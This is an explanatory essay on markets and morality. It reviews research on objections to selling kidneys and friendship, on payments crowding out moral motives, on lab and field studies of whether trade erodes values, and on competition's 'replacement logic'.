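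Defenders of markets reply that people decide what payment expresses and can change it. Many people love pets they bought, and the meaning of life insurance has already changed. If a culture regarded anaesthetics as an insult to God, they argue, patients would suffer because of what anaesthetics symbolised, and it would be sensible to change that meaning.

Layman (2016), in *Expressive Objections to Markets*, accepts all of that but says it misses the point. A cruel joke about one's mother is disrespectful even in a society that takes such jokes as a sign of strength. Similarly, someone who bids for a child treats the child as a thing with a price, whatever bidding symbolises. Jonker (2019), in *The Meaning of a Market and the Meaning of "Meaning"*, reaches a similar result by separating what a practice expresses, which people can revise, from what it indicates, as smoke indicates fire. If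 prostitution makes some women into servants of men, the problem is the servitude, and a new attitude to prostitution won't remove it. Brennan and Jaworski seem to be right about symbols, but the better objections to markets don't depend on what markets symbolise.

#### Kidneys

Most countries ban the sale of kidneys. Before the United States did so in 1984, a doctor told Congress that buying and selling parts of people treats people as things. Brennan and Jaworski reply that the ban fixes the price at zero, which predictably causes a shortage. If a regulated market would end the shortage, enrich poor sellers and exploit nobody, then patients would be dying because of a ban that only symbolises respect for people.

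Their case is strong on those assumptions. Nobody thinks that a man becomes a thing by giving his sister a kidney, and a bought kidney works as well as a donated one. Layman could answer that paying for a kidney still treats the body wrongly, but that claim needs an argument, and he does not offer one.

Satz's questions are harder to answer because they challenge the assumptions. A review of *Markets without Limits*, Brennan and Jaworski's 2015 book, mentions two standard safeguards: medical and psychiatric counselling for sellers, and subsidies for patients who can't pay. Counselling helps with weak agency and subsidies make access fairer, but neither does much for a seller who fully understands the operation and is selling because he owes money. A kidney market could even hurt people who never sell. If moneylenders came to treat a spare kidney as security, a borrower who refused to part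 with hers might get worse terms than before. Satz makes the general point against Arrow that an extra option can remove a better one. Whether a kidney market would do this depends on facts about debt and poverty, and hardly at all on the meaning of kidneys.

#### Friendship

Money may not be able to buy friendship at all. Sandel thinks it dissolves the friendship or turns it into something else, and Sparks explains why in *Can't Buy Me Love*. Some attitudes are defined by the reasons behind them. To admire someone is to respond to something admirable, and a payment isn't admirable. So a person can give admiration, love or friendship but cannot sell it. If Sparks is right, this refutes one of Brennan and Jaworski's slogans, which von Platz quotes in *Person to Person*: "if you can give it away to someone, you can sell it to her". It does not refute their moral thesis, since something can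 be impossible to buy without being wrong to pay for.

Sparks therefore adds that a purchase always shows a preference, in any culture, so someone who keeps buying company and never tries to make friends prefers the bought kind. Brennan and Jaworski answer in *Come On, Come On, Love Me for the Money* that a buyer's preferences may be sound. A widower who pays a companion to visit may long for a friend but not have one, and Sparks himself accepts that a purchase reveals much less when the buyer cannot get the alternative.

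*Yes, Friendship and Love Can Be Bought and Sold* (2026) gives a more radical reply, arguing that philosophers have compared paid relationships with an ideal that few unpaid ones meet. It finds the core features of ordinary friendship and love in virtual companionship, healthcare companions, Victorian ladies' companions and companionship in sex work. It also argues that people can decide to care for someone, and that a fee need not determine how they value each other.

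These cases are good evidence that money doesn't always destroy friendship, but weaker evidence that money buys it. If the widower stopped paying his companion and she still visited, he had been paying for her time, not her friendship. If she stopped visiting, he may only have bought company, although she may also have grown fond of him and need the hours for another job. For the critics, the greater danger is probably the one in Hirsch's childminding example. If enough people buy company, those who would rather make friends may find fewer others who want to.

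### A current case against efficiency

The labour journalist Hamilton Nolan restated the critics' case in *Against Efficiency*, published in In These Times in October 2026. He argues that people will always lose a contest of efficiency against corporations and machines, so they should refuse to compete on those terms. He calls human inefficiency "a positive value". He says democracy is slow because it involves listening to everybody, and trade unions are less efficient than companies for the same reason. People also want to take naps, get lost and daydream, he adds. Nolan notes that American corporate profits reached 18% of national income in the second quarter of 2026, their highest share since the Second World War, while labour's share fell to its lowest since the 1950s.

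An economist could object that Nolan has the wrong target. Taking a nap is efficient if it is worth more to someone than the wages she gives up for it. Nolan attacks output per hour, or profit, which is a narrower objective than giving people what they value most.

That answers his point about naps, provided she can choose her hours and afford to lose the pay. It is a weaker answer about democracy, which people can't buy individually. The profit figures show who is gaining from the present economy, but not that anyone cares less about democracy or daydreaming. Nolan argues that people can keep caring about both and still lose them.

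## Does paying people weaken their other reasons to act?

Economists usually assume that motives add up, so that paying a blood donor gives them another reason to donate without weakening the reason they already had. Arrow made this assumption when he doubted that paying for blood would put donors off. Crowding out occurs when a payment or fine weakens an existing moral or social motive.

The economist Thomas Schelling, who worked at the White House in the early 1950s, remembered an example, which Bowles and Polanía-Reyes (2012), in *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences*, quote. Friday meetings often ran into the evening, and the chairman would suggest carrying on the next morning. Nobody objected. Then the President ordered overtime pay for Saturday work, and Saturday meetings "virtually disappeared". (This is only an anecdote, and a chairman who now had to find the money may have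 had his own reasons to stop calling them.)

### Why money might weaken a motive

Paying for a favour can make people treat it as a paid job. In an experiment by Heyman and Ariely, people said they were much less willing to help a stranger load a sofa into a van for a small sum than for nothing. A moderate sum made them more willing than no money. Presumably the small sum made them consider whether the pay was enough for the work, and they decided it wasn't. This kind of explanation fits about half of the 50 experiments that Bowles and Polanía-Reyes reviewed, more than any other kind does.

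Payment can also make a good deed less impressive to others. In a model by the economists Bénabou and Tirole, people do good partly so that others will think well of them. Once people are paid for a good deed, onlookers can't tell who is generous and who wants the money, so the deed earns less esteem.

Incentives also show people what the payer thinks of them. In December 2001, the Boston Fire Department replaced unlimited paid sick leave with a limit of 15 days a year. Ten times as many firefighters called in sick that Christmas and New Year's Day as the year before, and the commissioner cancelled their holiday bonuses. The next year they took 13,431 sick days, up from 6,432. They were apparently angry at being treated as shirkers, though losing the bonuses probably contributed.

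Some people dislike feeling controlled, even by a reward. In one experiment, children under two eagerly helped an adult retrieve objects, but helped 40% less often after researchers had rewarded them with a toy.

### When an incentive works anyway

Crowding out doesn't always make an incentive fail. In a simple version of Bowles and Polanía-Reyes's model, a person contributes

a = φ + s + λ₀(1 + λ_c + λ_m s),

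where φ is what she would do for her own benefit, s is the payment and λ₀ is what she adds out of public spirit when nobody pays her. The term λ_c is the share of public spirit that she gains or loses because there is any payment at all, and λ_m is the further change with each unit of payment.

Suppose a woman tidies her local park for 12 hours a month, two because she enjoys the park and ten out of public spirit. The council starts to pay her £s an hour, and each £1 would normally lead her to work one more hour a month. But being paid at all reduces her public spirit by 30%, so λ_c is −0.3. If λ_m is zero, she now works 2 + s + 7 hours a month.

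| Hourly payment | Hours if public spirit is unaffected | Hours with crowding out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 12 |
| £1 | 13 | 10 |
| £3 | 15 | 12 |
| £5 | 17 | 14 |

A payment below £3 drives out more hours than it brings in. A payment above £3 increases total hours, though by less than the council expected. If each extra pound also destroyed more than an hour's worth of public spirit, raising the payment would reduce hours further. Payment can't weaken public spirit in someone who has none, so that person responds as a textbook would predict.

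The last row matters most for interpreting the evidence, because at £5 the council gets more work than before even though the woman's public spirit is still weaker. So a rise in a paid activity doesn't show that payment left people's other reasons for doing it intact.

An experiment by Irlenbusch and Ruchala shows the same pattern with real money. They asked 192 German students to contribute to a common pot. With no bonus, a purely selfish player would have put in 25 units, and the students averaged 37. A small bonus for the top contributor made no significant difference. A large bonus raised the average to 53, but a selfish player would then have put in 50, so the part of the average contribution that went beyond self-interest shrank from 12 units to three.

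### Late parents in Haifa

The most famous evidence comes from Gneezy and Rustichini's *A Fine is a Price* (2000), which followed ten private nurseries in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks in 1998. The nurseries closed at four o'clock, and if a parent came late, a teacher had to wait with the child. The contract did not mention any penalty. At the start of the fifth week, six randomly chosen nurseries began to fine parents who were at least ten minutes late. The fine was 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child, when a babysitter charged 15 to 20 shekels an hour. At the start of week 17, the nurseries dropped the fine without explanation.

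| Average late pick-ups per nursery per week | Weeks 1–4 | Weeks 5–16 | Weeks 17–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six nurseries with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four nurseries without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled under the fine and stayed high once it was free to be late again.

Gneezy and Rustichini give two explanations and admit that their data don't show which is right. Parents may have seen the teacher's extra time as a kindness they shouldn't abuse, until the fine turned it into a service they could buy. Alternatively, parents may have feared that the manager would expel their child if they were often late. The fine then gave them reason to think that the worst she would do was charge them 10 shekels. On this second explanation, parents had been punctual out of fear, so the fine didn't weaken anyone's conscience.

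The pair repeated the study in ten nurseries and reported the results in *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (2005). Lateness rose again under the fine, and this time it rose significantly further after the fine ended. They also tracked individual families and found the increase was largest among those who had often been late before. This fits poorly with the idea that the fine destroyed parents' consideration for the teacher, since the most considerate parents had the most to lose. It fits better with parents learning that being late had only minor consequences.

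The rise in lateness has therefore held up once, in a test by the same researchers. Online survey versions of the nursery case have not reproduced it. Respondents said that a fine would make them come late less often, and the effect ended with the fine. But people do not always predict their own behaviour well, so the surveys are weaker evidence than a field trial by a second team would be.

### Nuclear waste in Switzerland

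In 1993 the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee surveyed residents of a Swiss community that was a possible site for a nuclear waste store. They published the results in *The Cost of Price Incentives* (1997). Of the residents surveyed, 50.8% said they would accept the store. The interviewers then asked the same people whether they would accept it if parliament paid every resident a yearly sum, which varied between groups from $2,175 to $6,525. Support fell to 24.6%.

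Mellström and Johannesson note in *Crowding Out in Blood Donation* that the amount made no significant difference. This suggests people were reacting to being offered money at all, perhaps because it felt like a bribe or implied that the store was dangerous. But it is also a reason for caution, because nobody was giving up real money by saying no, and some people who refused $6,525 in an interview might have accepted a real payment.

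Bonev, Emmenegger and colleagues later got a more conventional result from a randomised choice experiment. People were less willing to accept nuclear power when a waste store might be built nearby, and economic incentives reduced this free-riding, in which people want the electricity but not the waste. The experiment did not repeat the Swiss survey, so it is not a failed replication, but its result means that the Swiss figures can't be taken to show how people generally respond to compensation.

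### Blood

Mellström and Johannesson tested Titmuss's claim with an experiment. They invited 262 students in Gothenburg, none of them current blood donors, to take the health check that Swedes must pass before giving blood. Some students got no payment, and some got 50 kronor, about $7. The rest could take the 50 kronor or give it to a children's cancer charity.

| Agreed to the health check | No payment | 50 kronor | 50 kronor or charity |
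|---|---|---|---|
| All students | 43% | 33% | 44% |
| Women | 52% | 30% | 53% |

The differences for the whole group could easily have been due to chance. Among women, the drop was statistically significant in the simplest test, but only borderline once the researchers accounted for each woman's faculty. About a third of the men agreed regardless of the offer. The researchers had not planned to compare men and women, and splitting a sample after the fact can easily produce false patterns.

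A woman who took the 50 kronor could have given it to charity anyway, so the charity option added almost nothing in practical terms. But it let her show that she wasn't doing it for the money, as the theory about good impressions would predict.

Larger studies of actual donations mostly point the other way. Lacetera, Macis and Slonim (2013), in *Economic Rewards to Motivate Blood Donations*, challenged the World Health Organization's long-standing advice against rewarding donors. They reviewed field studies from Switzerland, Italy, the United States and Argentina, some of them their own. Of the 19 rewards in these studies, Macis writes, 18 increased donations, and more valuable rewards worked better. Only a free cholesterol test had no effect. The researchers also found no loss of safety where they could check for it, which was for 15 of the rewards, according to Freakonomics' *Is Paying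 for Blood a Good Idea After All?*

Some of the effects were large. WRVO (2013), an American public radio station, reported that a lottery ticket worth about $5 raised the donation rate among regular Swiss donors from 42% to 47%. In the United States, a $10 gift card raised the rate from 13% to 20%. In Italy, a paid day off increased yearly donations by 40%, according to University of Toronto Mississauga's *Economic incentives increase blood donations with no safety effects, says UTM research*. But Niza, Tung and Marteau (2013), in *Incentivizing Blood Donation*, pooled a smaller set of trials and found no clear effect on the chance that people would donate.

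Macis thinks the earlier studies were misleading because many used imaginary offers, or volunteers who knew a researcher was watching and wanted to look good. This criticism is fair, but not all of it applies to the Gothenburg students, who had a real offer and a bus waiting outside. He also points out that the field studies mostly presented rewards as tokens of appreciation, often just for turning up, whereas earlier research often offered cash for donating. So the prediction that rewards reduce the blood supply has done badly in tests of gift cards and days off, but it has been tested much less with cash.

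### How incentives can support morals

Samuel Bowles, an economist at the Santa Fe Institute, argues in *The Moral Economy* (reviewed in Kranton 2021) that "incentives cannot alone provide the foundations of good governance" but that good policy can make incentives and morals reinforce each other. This effect, called crowding in, appeared to some degree in 31% of the experiments in his survey with Polanía-Reyes.

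Juan Camilo Cárdenas ran a game with Colombian villagers who lived off shared natural resources. Each villager chose how much to take from a common stock. With no penalty, they took 44% less than selfish players would have. With a small fine for taking too much, they took 55% less than selfish players would have. Besides making overuse more expensive, the fine seems to have strengthened the villagers' own restraint. Something similar happens when players can pay to fine those who contribute nothing to a common pot.

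The effect of an incentive depends largely on who imposes it and what people take it to mean. A fine from neighbours who bear the same burden can remind people of a shared rule, while one from a distant manager may look like an insult or a bill. In Norway, fines intended to shorten hospital stays lengthened them, while England greatly shortened stays with a policy that appealed to hospital managers' pride and shame.

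By the same reasoning, a notice telling the nursery parents that the teachers were tired and would receive the fines might have reminded them why lateness mattered. In Haifa the owner kept the fines, and the teachers got nothing extra.

### Does the effect last or spread?

If a payment weakens a motive only while the payment is on offer, people haven't come to hold the underlying value less. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes illustrate this with pasta, which they both ate more of while living in Italy. If they went back to potatoes and arepas at home, they had only been responding to their surroundings, but if they kept eating pasta, their tastes had changed, as values do when they erode.

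The nursery parents kept arriving late after the fine ended, but they had also learned how little the nursery would do about it. Evidence from blood donation is mixed. *Time for Blood* (Lacetera and Macis, 2012) found that donors who had qualified for paid leave kept giving more often after they stopped qualifying. *Rewarding Altruism*, by Lacetera, Macis and Slonim, reports an experiment with nearly 100,000 people. Donations dipped just after a reward ended, largely because people had donated early to collect it. But people given a surprise reward donated less afterwards than people given nothing. Lacetera and colleagues suspect that the surprise damaged some donors' own motivation.

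The most direct test of erosion comes from Sweden. Schneider, Campos-Mercade and colleagues (2023), in *Financial incentives for vaccination do not have negative unintended consequences*, followed 5,019 people, 1,131 of whom had received a random offer of 200 kronor (about $24) for a first COVID-19 vaccination. The offer raised uptake by 4 percentage points. People who received it were no less likely than the others to have an unpaid second or third dose, get a flu jab or give blood. They also felt just as strong a moral duty to be vaccinated and trusted the providers just as much.

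For every outcome, the researchers could rule out harm as large as 0.2 standard deviations, the conventional threshold for a small effect. On a yes-or-no question that divides people evenly, that is ten percentage points, so they could have missed a slight loss of civic feeling. About a third of the participants also skipped the first survey, although official records of second doses covered all of them.

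Payments might affect people who never receive them. Ternovski, Jilke and colleagues (2025), in *Financial Incentives for COVID-19 Vaccination*, tested this on all 41,548 registered adults in the German city of Ravensburg, apart from a few exclusions. At half the addresses, one resident got a letter offering up to €40. The offer made no significant difference to those who received it, but the people they lived with were less likely to get a booster at the advertised events (0.98% against 1.26%). The gap was no longer significant once the researchers counted later, unadvertised events. Some people may have put off their booster to avoid the queues, which would have nothing to do with their values.

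*Do COVID-19 Vaccination Policies Backfire?*, a 2023 review, found little evidence that payments undermine vaccination. But it found some sign that they lead people to see vaccination as something one does for pay, and concluded that the gains in vaccination would probably be short-lived.

So the best recent evidence suggests that a single payment does not do lasting, general damage to people's morals. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes describe a slower process that these trials could not have detected. People learn values partly by copying those around them. If a town pays everyone who volunteers, a child growing up there can't tell which volunteers would have come without pay. She may conclude that few people are public-spirited, and become less so herself. To test this, researchers would have to compare communities that had relied on payment to different degrees while a generation of children grew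 up.

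## Does taking part in markets make people less moral?

Besides paying each other, people in markets bargain, compete and deal with strangers, and any of these could affect how they treat others. Some researchers have tested this by creating small markets in the laboratory, and others by comparing people or places with more and less exposure to trade. The headline claim that markets erode morals comes from the laboratory work, but most of the comparisons suggest the opposite.

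### Money or a mouse

In 2012 the economists Armin Falk and Nora Szech offered people in Bonn money to let a mouse die, and they published the results a year later in *Morals and Markets*. The mice were left over from animal experiments, and laboratories would otherwise have killed them. Participants first watched a video of mice suffocating in gas. Some then made a single choice alone. They could take €10 and let the mouse die, or refuse and have the researchers buy the mouse and look after it.

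Others bargained in pairs, a seller and a buyer, over how to divide €20. If they agreed on a split, they kept the money and the mouse died; otherwise the mouse lived and neither got anything. They played ten rounds, and the researchers drew one at random to count.

Of the people who chose alone, 46.0% took the €10, while 72.2% of the sellers were willing to accept €10 or less in at least one round. In larger markets, with several buyers and sellers, the figure was 75.9%.

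Falk and Szech thought that trading made people feel less guilty because two people share the blame for a deal and haggling draws their attention to the money. In a press release carried by idw, a German science news service, Falk adds that traders can tell themselves somebody else would have made the deal anyway. Szech expects no such effect for goods that harm nobody, because there is no guilt to share.

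The pair concluded that markets erode moral values. Legal Planet's *On our reading list* (2013) objected that "erode" implies a lasting change, which the experiment couldn't show. The experiment measured what people did in one session, so at most it showed that they subordinated their moral values during that session.

### Was the market responsible?

Breyer and Weimann (2014), in *Of Morals, Markets and Mice*, accepted the figures but thought Falk and Szech had swapped the market and non-market labels. Most buyers never bargain. A shopper who sees fair-trade chocolate beside the ordinary kind can only decide whether to pay the extra, and the person choosing alone between €10 and a mouse's life is in the same position. On this reading, people behaved better in the market than outside it. This describes supermarkets reasonably well, but it fits wholesale trade and used-car sales less well,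 because people do haggle there.

Their second objection was that Falk and Szech should have counted the mice that died. Mice died in 45.9% of the individual choices and 47.7% of the bargains, which is practically the same. More people were willing to make a deal when they bargained, but each deal required two willing people.

Falk and Szech answered that if bargaining left people's morals unchanged, each trader would have a 45.9% chance of being willing to deal for €10. Both would then be willing only 21.1% of the time, far below the observed 47.7%. Breyer and Weimann replied that a deal doesn't require both traders to accept €10, because someone who would settle for €4 can make a deal with someone who holds out for €16. The right benchmark is therefore above 21.1%, but calculating it would require knowing every trader's lowest acceptable price.

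The objection that mattered most in the end was that Falk and Szech had changed several things at once. The people who bargained differed from those who chose alone in how the price was set, in how many people shared the decision, and in playing ten rounds instead of one. Any of these might have caused the difference. (Breyer and Weimann also complain that nobody asked the participants beforehand whether they thought killing mice was wrong, or whether they owned a cat that did it regularly.)

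In *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020) separated the effect of bargaining from that of repetition, using a patient in place of the mouse. Students in Zurich could either take a share of 20 Swiss francs or have the researchers give 60 francs to a charity that pays for leprosy surgery in India. In a separate group, 61 of 62 people expected most people to judge taking the money inappropriate.

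Falk and Szech compared a single decision made alone with ten rounds of bargaining. Bartling and colleagues ran both and added the two missing combinations, a single round of bargaining and ten rounds of deciding without bargaining. In all four versions, the decision was how to split 20 francs between two people. Without bargaining, one person accepted or refused each of the 21 possible splits, and the other received whatever resulted.

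| Would give up the donation for 10 francs or less | One round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| One person decides | 41.2% | 69.4% |
| Two people bargain | 41.8% | 74.5% |

The top left and bottom right figures closely reproduce Falk and Szech's result. But nearly all of the increase came from repetition. Bargaining made almost no difference in a single round, and the gap of five percentage points over ten rounds could easily have been due to chance.

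Some of that increase comes from how both studies counted. They classified people in the ten-round versions by the lowest price they accepted in any round, so someone who accepted once and refused nine times counted as willing. When Bartling and colleagues used each person's median price instead, the figures fell to 57.1% without bargaining and 56.6% with it, still about 15 points higher than in a single round.

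They suggest that "moral licensing" explains the rest, with people who behave well in one round feeling entitled to behave worse in another. About 40% of those who decided alone for ten rounds never changed their price, and these people were no more willing to take the money than people who decided only once. Of those whose price did change, 89.5% would give up the donation for 10 francs or less in their worst round, and 42.1% in their best. People may also have taken each round less seriously because it had only a one in ten chance of counting.

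This is strong evidence against Falk and Szech's interpretation, but it doesn't prove that markets are harmless, as Bartling and colleagues acknowledge. With about 100 people in each group, they could have missed a real difference of ten percentage points. Bargaining also hides the lowest amount a person would accept, because someone who would have taken 5 francs may be offered 10. The researchers checked for this by counting everyone who would accept any amount up to 20 francs, and still found no significant effect of the market.

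### Forty-five tests of competition

If a detail such as the number of rounds can decide the result, a team with a different design might well have reached a different conclusion. Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Competition and moral behavior*. They invited research teams to design an online experiment on whether competition affects moral behaviour, received 95 designs and ran 45, chosen largely at random. They randomly assigned 18,123 people to these experiments, about 400 to each.

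The teams tested very different things. In one design, people solved puzzles and reported their own scores, and those competing earned a 70p bonus for reporting a higher score than a rival, which gave them a reason to lie. In another, groups of 25 competed for £10 by positioning sliders on a screen, and then each person chose how much of 50p to give to charity. In a third, people could earn symbolic medals for encoding words and could pay a little to raise or lower the others' earnings. None of these three designs involves buying or selling, so the project is better evidence about competition than about markets as a whole.

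Pooling all 45 designs gave a small effect of −0.086 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.144 to −0.027). If we picked a competitor and a non-competitor at random, the competitor would have behaved worse about 52 times in 100. Four designs had markedly more dropouts in one group than the other, and excluding them shrinks the effect to −0.066.

Individual designs disagreed. Seven found at least suggestive evidence that competition made people behave worse, two found that it made them behave better, and the other 36 found nothing clear. Chance alone would produce some disagreement, but not this much. Huber and colleagues estimate that the true effects of the designs, the results each would give with unlimited participants, have a standard deviation of 0.169. The average standard error from sampling a limited number of people was 0.108. Together these make the uncertainty of a single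 experiment

√(0.108² + 0.169²) ≈ 0.20.

About 95% of results should lie within two of these units of the average, so one reasonable experiment could find anything from −0.477 to 0.308. The lower figure would be respectable support for Marx, and the higher for Montesquieu. Recruiting more people reduces only the sampling error, so even an enormous experiment with a single design could find anything from −0.415 to 0.246. If the true effects follow a bell curve, competition improves behaviour in about three in ten of the designs that a competent team might choose.

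Nobody yet knows which features of a design matter. Other teams' ratings of a design's quality did not predict its result. Huber and colleagues also sorted the designs by the kind of moral behaviour they measured, whether winners earned money, and whether behaving badly helped people win, but these three features together explained only 6.4% of the variation in results. All 45 experiments took place online among strangers, and people might behave differently when competing against a colleague or a neighbour.

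One of the 45 teams thinks that losing may matter more than competing. It had pairs play a number-guessing game and then tested each person's honesty. Competition had a small overall effect that could have been due to chance. When the team separated winners from losers, it found that the losers had become less honest, by 0.34 standard deviations, while the winners had not changed, according to *Does competition make us less moral?*, a Medical Xpress article by a team member. The team found this pattern by exploring its data afterwards, and nobody had replicated it when the article appeared. If the pattern holds up, it would matter a good deal for markets where a few sellers win most of the business.

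### Societies that trade

Laboratory participants in Bonn or Zurich have bought and sold things all their lives, so an hour more or less of trading is a weak test of how markets affect people. Studies of societies can look at much longer exposure, but that exposure isn't randomly assigned, so any link between markets and honesty may arise because honest people find it easier to trade.

*Market exposure and human morality* (Enke, 2023) compared the folklore of 943 pre-industrial groups, using a catalogue of 2,564 story motifs. Enke scored each group's stories for words about trade and money, and for words about helping others, trust, moral emotions such as guilt, and universal values such as justice and tolerance. Groups whose folklore had more to do with markets scored higher on all four moral measures. A group one standard deviation higher on the market index scored, on average, 0.29 standard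 deviations higher on helping others and 0.44 higher on moral emotions, with trust and universal values in between.

To rule out other explanations, Enke compared groups living less than 100 kilometres apart and found the same pattern. He then used two geographic features that encourage trade: closeness to old trade routes and a varied local environment, where people in different ecological zones have different goods to exchange. This method uses only the part of a group's market score that these features predict. A group's morals did not create its local environment, so a link between that part and morality suggests that trade shapes morals and not just the reverse.

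The argument works only if geography affects morals through trade alone. Trade routes also carried religions, and Enke measures the routes with a method taken from research on the spread of Islam. His own checks show that groups that believe in a moralising god score higher on his moral measures. The results are similar when he uses ecological variety alone, which partly addresses this concern. But the effect on universal values is at least three times as large with his geographical method as in the simple correlation. This could be because the market index is noisy or because geography also affects morals in other ways. When he compares only groups within the same modern country, the effect on trust estimated with this method is no longer significant.

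Counting words is also a crude way to measure morals. A tale about a merchant who swindles a trusting widow would raise a group's scores for both markets and trust.

Agneman and Chevrot-Bianco (2023) observed behaviour instead, in experiments for *Market Participation and Moral Decision-Making* with 543 people in 13 villages in Greenland. Some residents there earn their living in the market, while others still depend heavily on hunting, fishing and personal exchange. Players rolled a die in private and earned more for reporting a higher number, according to Marginal Revolution's *The Invisible Hand Increases Trust, Cooperation, and Universal Moral Action*. Nobody could catch an individual cheat, but honest reports of a six-sided die roll average 3.5, so a group averaging 4.5 almost certainly includes people who lied. In some versions, a high report cost somebody else money.

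People who worked in the market reported honestly, while people in the traditional economy tended to cheat unless doing so would harm a fellow villager. They still tended to cheat when it would harm outsiders.

Comparing people within the same village removes differences in climate, local government and history, but it doesn't explain why one neighbour took a paid job while another went on hunting. The researchers checked for differences in income, childhood, kinship, religion and several other things, and none explained the result. But someone already at ease with strangers might be more likely to look for paid work, and no list of checks can fully rule that out. The game may also have meant different things to the two groups. A hunter who has little to do with visiting researchers might not see much wrong in misreporting a dice roll to get money from one.

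Research among the Oromo people of Ethiopia suggests how markets could make people more honest. The University of Warwick's *New research* describes the economist Devesh Rustagi's finding that distance from a market shaped people's civic norms. Oromo traders announce their clan when they meet at the market. If one of them cheats a customer, the whole clan can suffer, so clans police their own members and people learn that they can trust strangers. This resembles the old *doux commerce* argument about reputation, except that the clan's reputation is at stake rather than the merchant's.

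### American counties and the railways

The strongest attempt so far to isolate the effect of markets is Posch and Raz's *Doux Commerce* (2025), which studies the United States between 1850 and 1920, when the railways grew from 8,996 to 237,675 miles of track. They measured how easily people in each county could reach markets elsewhere, and used census records, newspapers, election returns, tax records and patents to track changes in culture. As market access grew, people became more tolerant, more trusting of strangers and more likely to cooperate with them.

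A county that gets a railway may already be booming, and the boom could change its culture. To address this, *Markets Make Humans WEIRDer* (Posch and Raz, 2024), an earlier draft, holds local track constant and concentrates on changes in market access that come from track built elsewhere. Suppose a county in Ohio lays no new track in the 1870s, but a line opens hundreds of miles to the west and connects to its existing railway. Its farmers can now sell to more towns.

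They also tracked the names that families gave their children before and after moving. A name common only in one area suggests attachment to the local community, while a nationally common one suggests a wider identity. Before moving, families bound for well-connected counties and those bound for more isolated ones showed similar naming trends. Afterwards, families in well-connected counties gave new babies names that were less local than the others did. The difference appeared within a year, lasted at least a decade and was concentrated among people in industries that depended on trade. The later version reports no sign that well-connected counties had attracted people who were already more universalist.

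A child's name is weak evidence of the parents' morality, though. Parents who call a son William may be no kinder to strangers than their neighbours are, and a change in naming within a year could mean only that parents copied the names they heard in town. The measures of behaviour in the 2025 version make the case stronger.

Distant railways could also have affected a county by bringing in ideas, migrants or money. In their 2024 draft, Posch and Raz tested for such influences and found that most had no clear link to market access after accounting for local track. Legal institutions were the exception. Better courts would also make it safer to deal with strangers, so they may explain part of the effect that Posch and Raz attribute to trade itself.

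However, the same research found that greater market access reduced the support people got from their relatives. Families became less likely to look after orphans, disabled people and the elderly at home, according to *Do Markets Make Us Moral?* (2026), Slashdot's summary of a *Financial Times* article.

### Do the two kinds of evidence conflict?

The laboratory studies and the studies of societies conflict less than the headlines suggest, because they compare different things. The laboratory studies place people with similar upbringings under different rules for an hour. The studies of societies compare people who have lived differently, and usually test them when they are not trading. The same wholesaler might return a stranger's lost wallet and also buy from a dangerous factory because a competitor would do so anyway. Returning the wallet would count as evidence for gentle commerce, while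 buying from the factory is the kind of behaviour that worried Falk and Szech.

In *Three Essays on the Behavioral Ecology of Markets and Capitalism*, Garrison (2026) combined 242 experiments and found some support for this distinction. People treated others less generously in conditions typical of markets, such as anonymous or one-off dealings, but living in a country with more exposure to markets made no difference. That suggests markets affect what people do at the time more than what they value, although the comparisons between countries also did not show the gains that Enke and others report.

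Garrison also analysed folklore and ethnographic texts, this time separating markets from capitalism. Markets were associated with slightly more concern for others, and capitalism with less concern. So trade between villages may have quite different effects from an economy in which a few people own the businesses and most work for them.

Most of the favourable evidence concerns people for whom markets were fairly new or expanding fast. It may not apply to adding another market in a rich country that already has thousands. Chen and Reinhart (2024), in *Markets and Morality*, found that payment for work strengthened people's commitment to moral rules, especially towards outsiders, but that this effect reversed in richer countries.

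Whether markets weaken family ties depends on how those ties are measured. In a 2019 book quoted by Cafe Hayek (2023), the economists Virgil Storr and Ginny Choi report that people trust family and neighbours equally in market and non-market societies, and that trust in more distant people falls off faster in non-market societies. In the Greenland game, too, the people who worked in the market were honest with fellow villagers as well as outsiders. But trusting relatives is different from living with them. *Market integration and the changing nature of social interactions in agricultural populations* reports that women in more market-oriented communities had fewer relatives in their social networks, although the networks were no smaller.

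This trade-off is easy to miss in Enke's measure of universal values, which compares how often stories involve justice and fairness with how often they involve family, homeland and obedience. A group could therefore score higher because its stories involved fairness more often or because they involved family less often.

Suppose a shopkeeper has one job to fill, and her cousin needs it but a stranger would do it better. Turning the cousin away would be a betrayal in a society built on kinship, while hiring him would be nepotism in one built on impartial rules. If markets move people from the first view to the second, data can't show whether that is moral progress or erosion, because the answer depends on whether people owe everyone equal consideration or owe most to their own families.

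But some of the disagreement is about facts. An orphan in a well-connected county in 1900 was less likely to grow up with an aunt than one in an isolated county. Whether that was bad for the child depends on what the aunt was like and who looked after the child instead, and census records of who lived with whom can't show whether the child was worse off.

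## Does competition force firms to give up their values?

People can keep their values and still go against them at work, because they expect a competitor to take any business they turn down. An arms maker can say that a dictator would have bought the weapons elsewhere. Banks that sell toxic products, doctors who overprescribe opioids and farmers who keep animals in cages offer the same defence, that if they didn't do it, someone else would. Dewatripont and Tirole (2023), in *The Morality of Markets*, call this the "replacement logic".

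The argument has three premises: the supplier cares about harm, she cares about the total amount rather than whether she causes it herself, and customers prefer suppliers who behave badly. Customers may have this preference because other people suffer the harm, because they are giving in to a temptation they will regret, or because the supplier has misled them.

People do seem to reason this way. Dewatripont and Tirole cite a variant of the mouse experiment in which each of eight people could take €10, and the mouse had a chance of surviving only if all eight refused. Many more people took the money than when one person decided alone.

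Dewatripont and Tirole show that the usual conclusion, that more competition leaves less room for scruples, doesn't follow from its premises.

### How the effects of competition can cancel out

Suppose a dealer sells 1,000 used cars a year and is deciding whether to tell buyers about a small fault that the cars share. Buyers who know about it will pay £10 less. With invented figures, this is what happens if she mentions the fault and keeps her price the same:

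| | Weak competition | Fierce competition |
|---|---|---|
| Profit on each car | £1,000 | £100 |
| Customers she loses | 10 | 100 |
| Profit she loses | £10,000 | £10,000 |

Fierce competition makes honesty lose her ten times as many customers, but it has also cut the profit on each customer to a tenth. The two balance because she has already chosen her best price. To buyers, hearing about the fault is like a £10 price rise. An actual £10 rise would have brought in about £10,000 and lost her those same customers. If they had been worth less than that to her, she would have raised her price already, and if they had been worth more, she would have lowered it. (This is exact only for small changes.)

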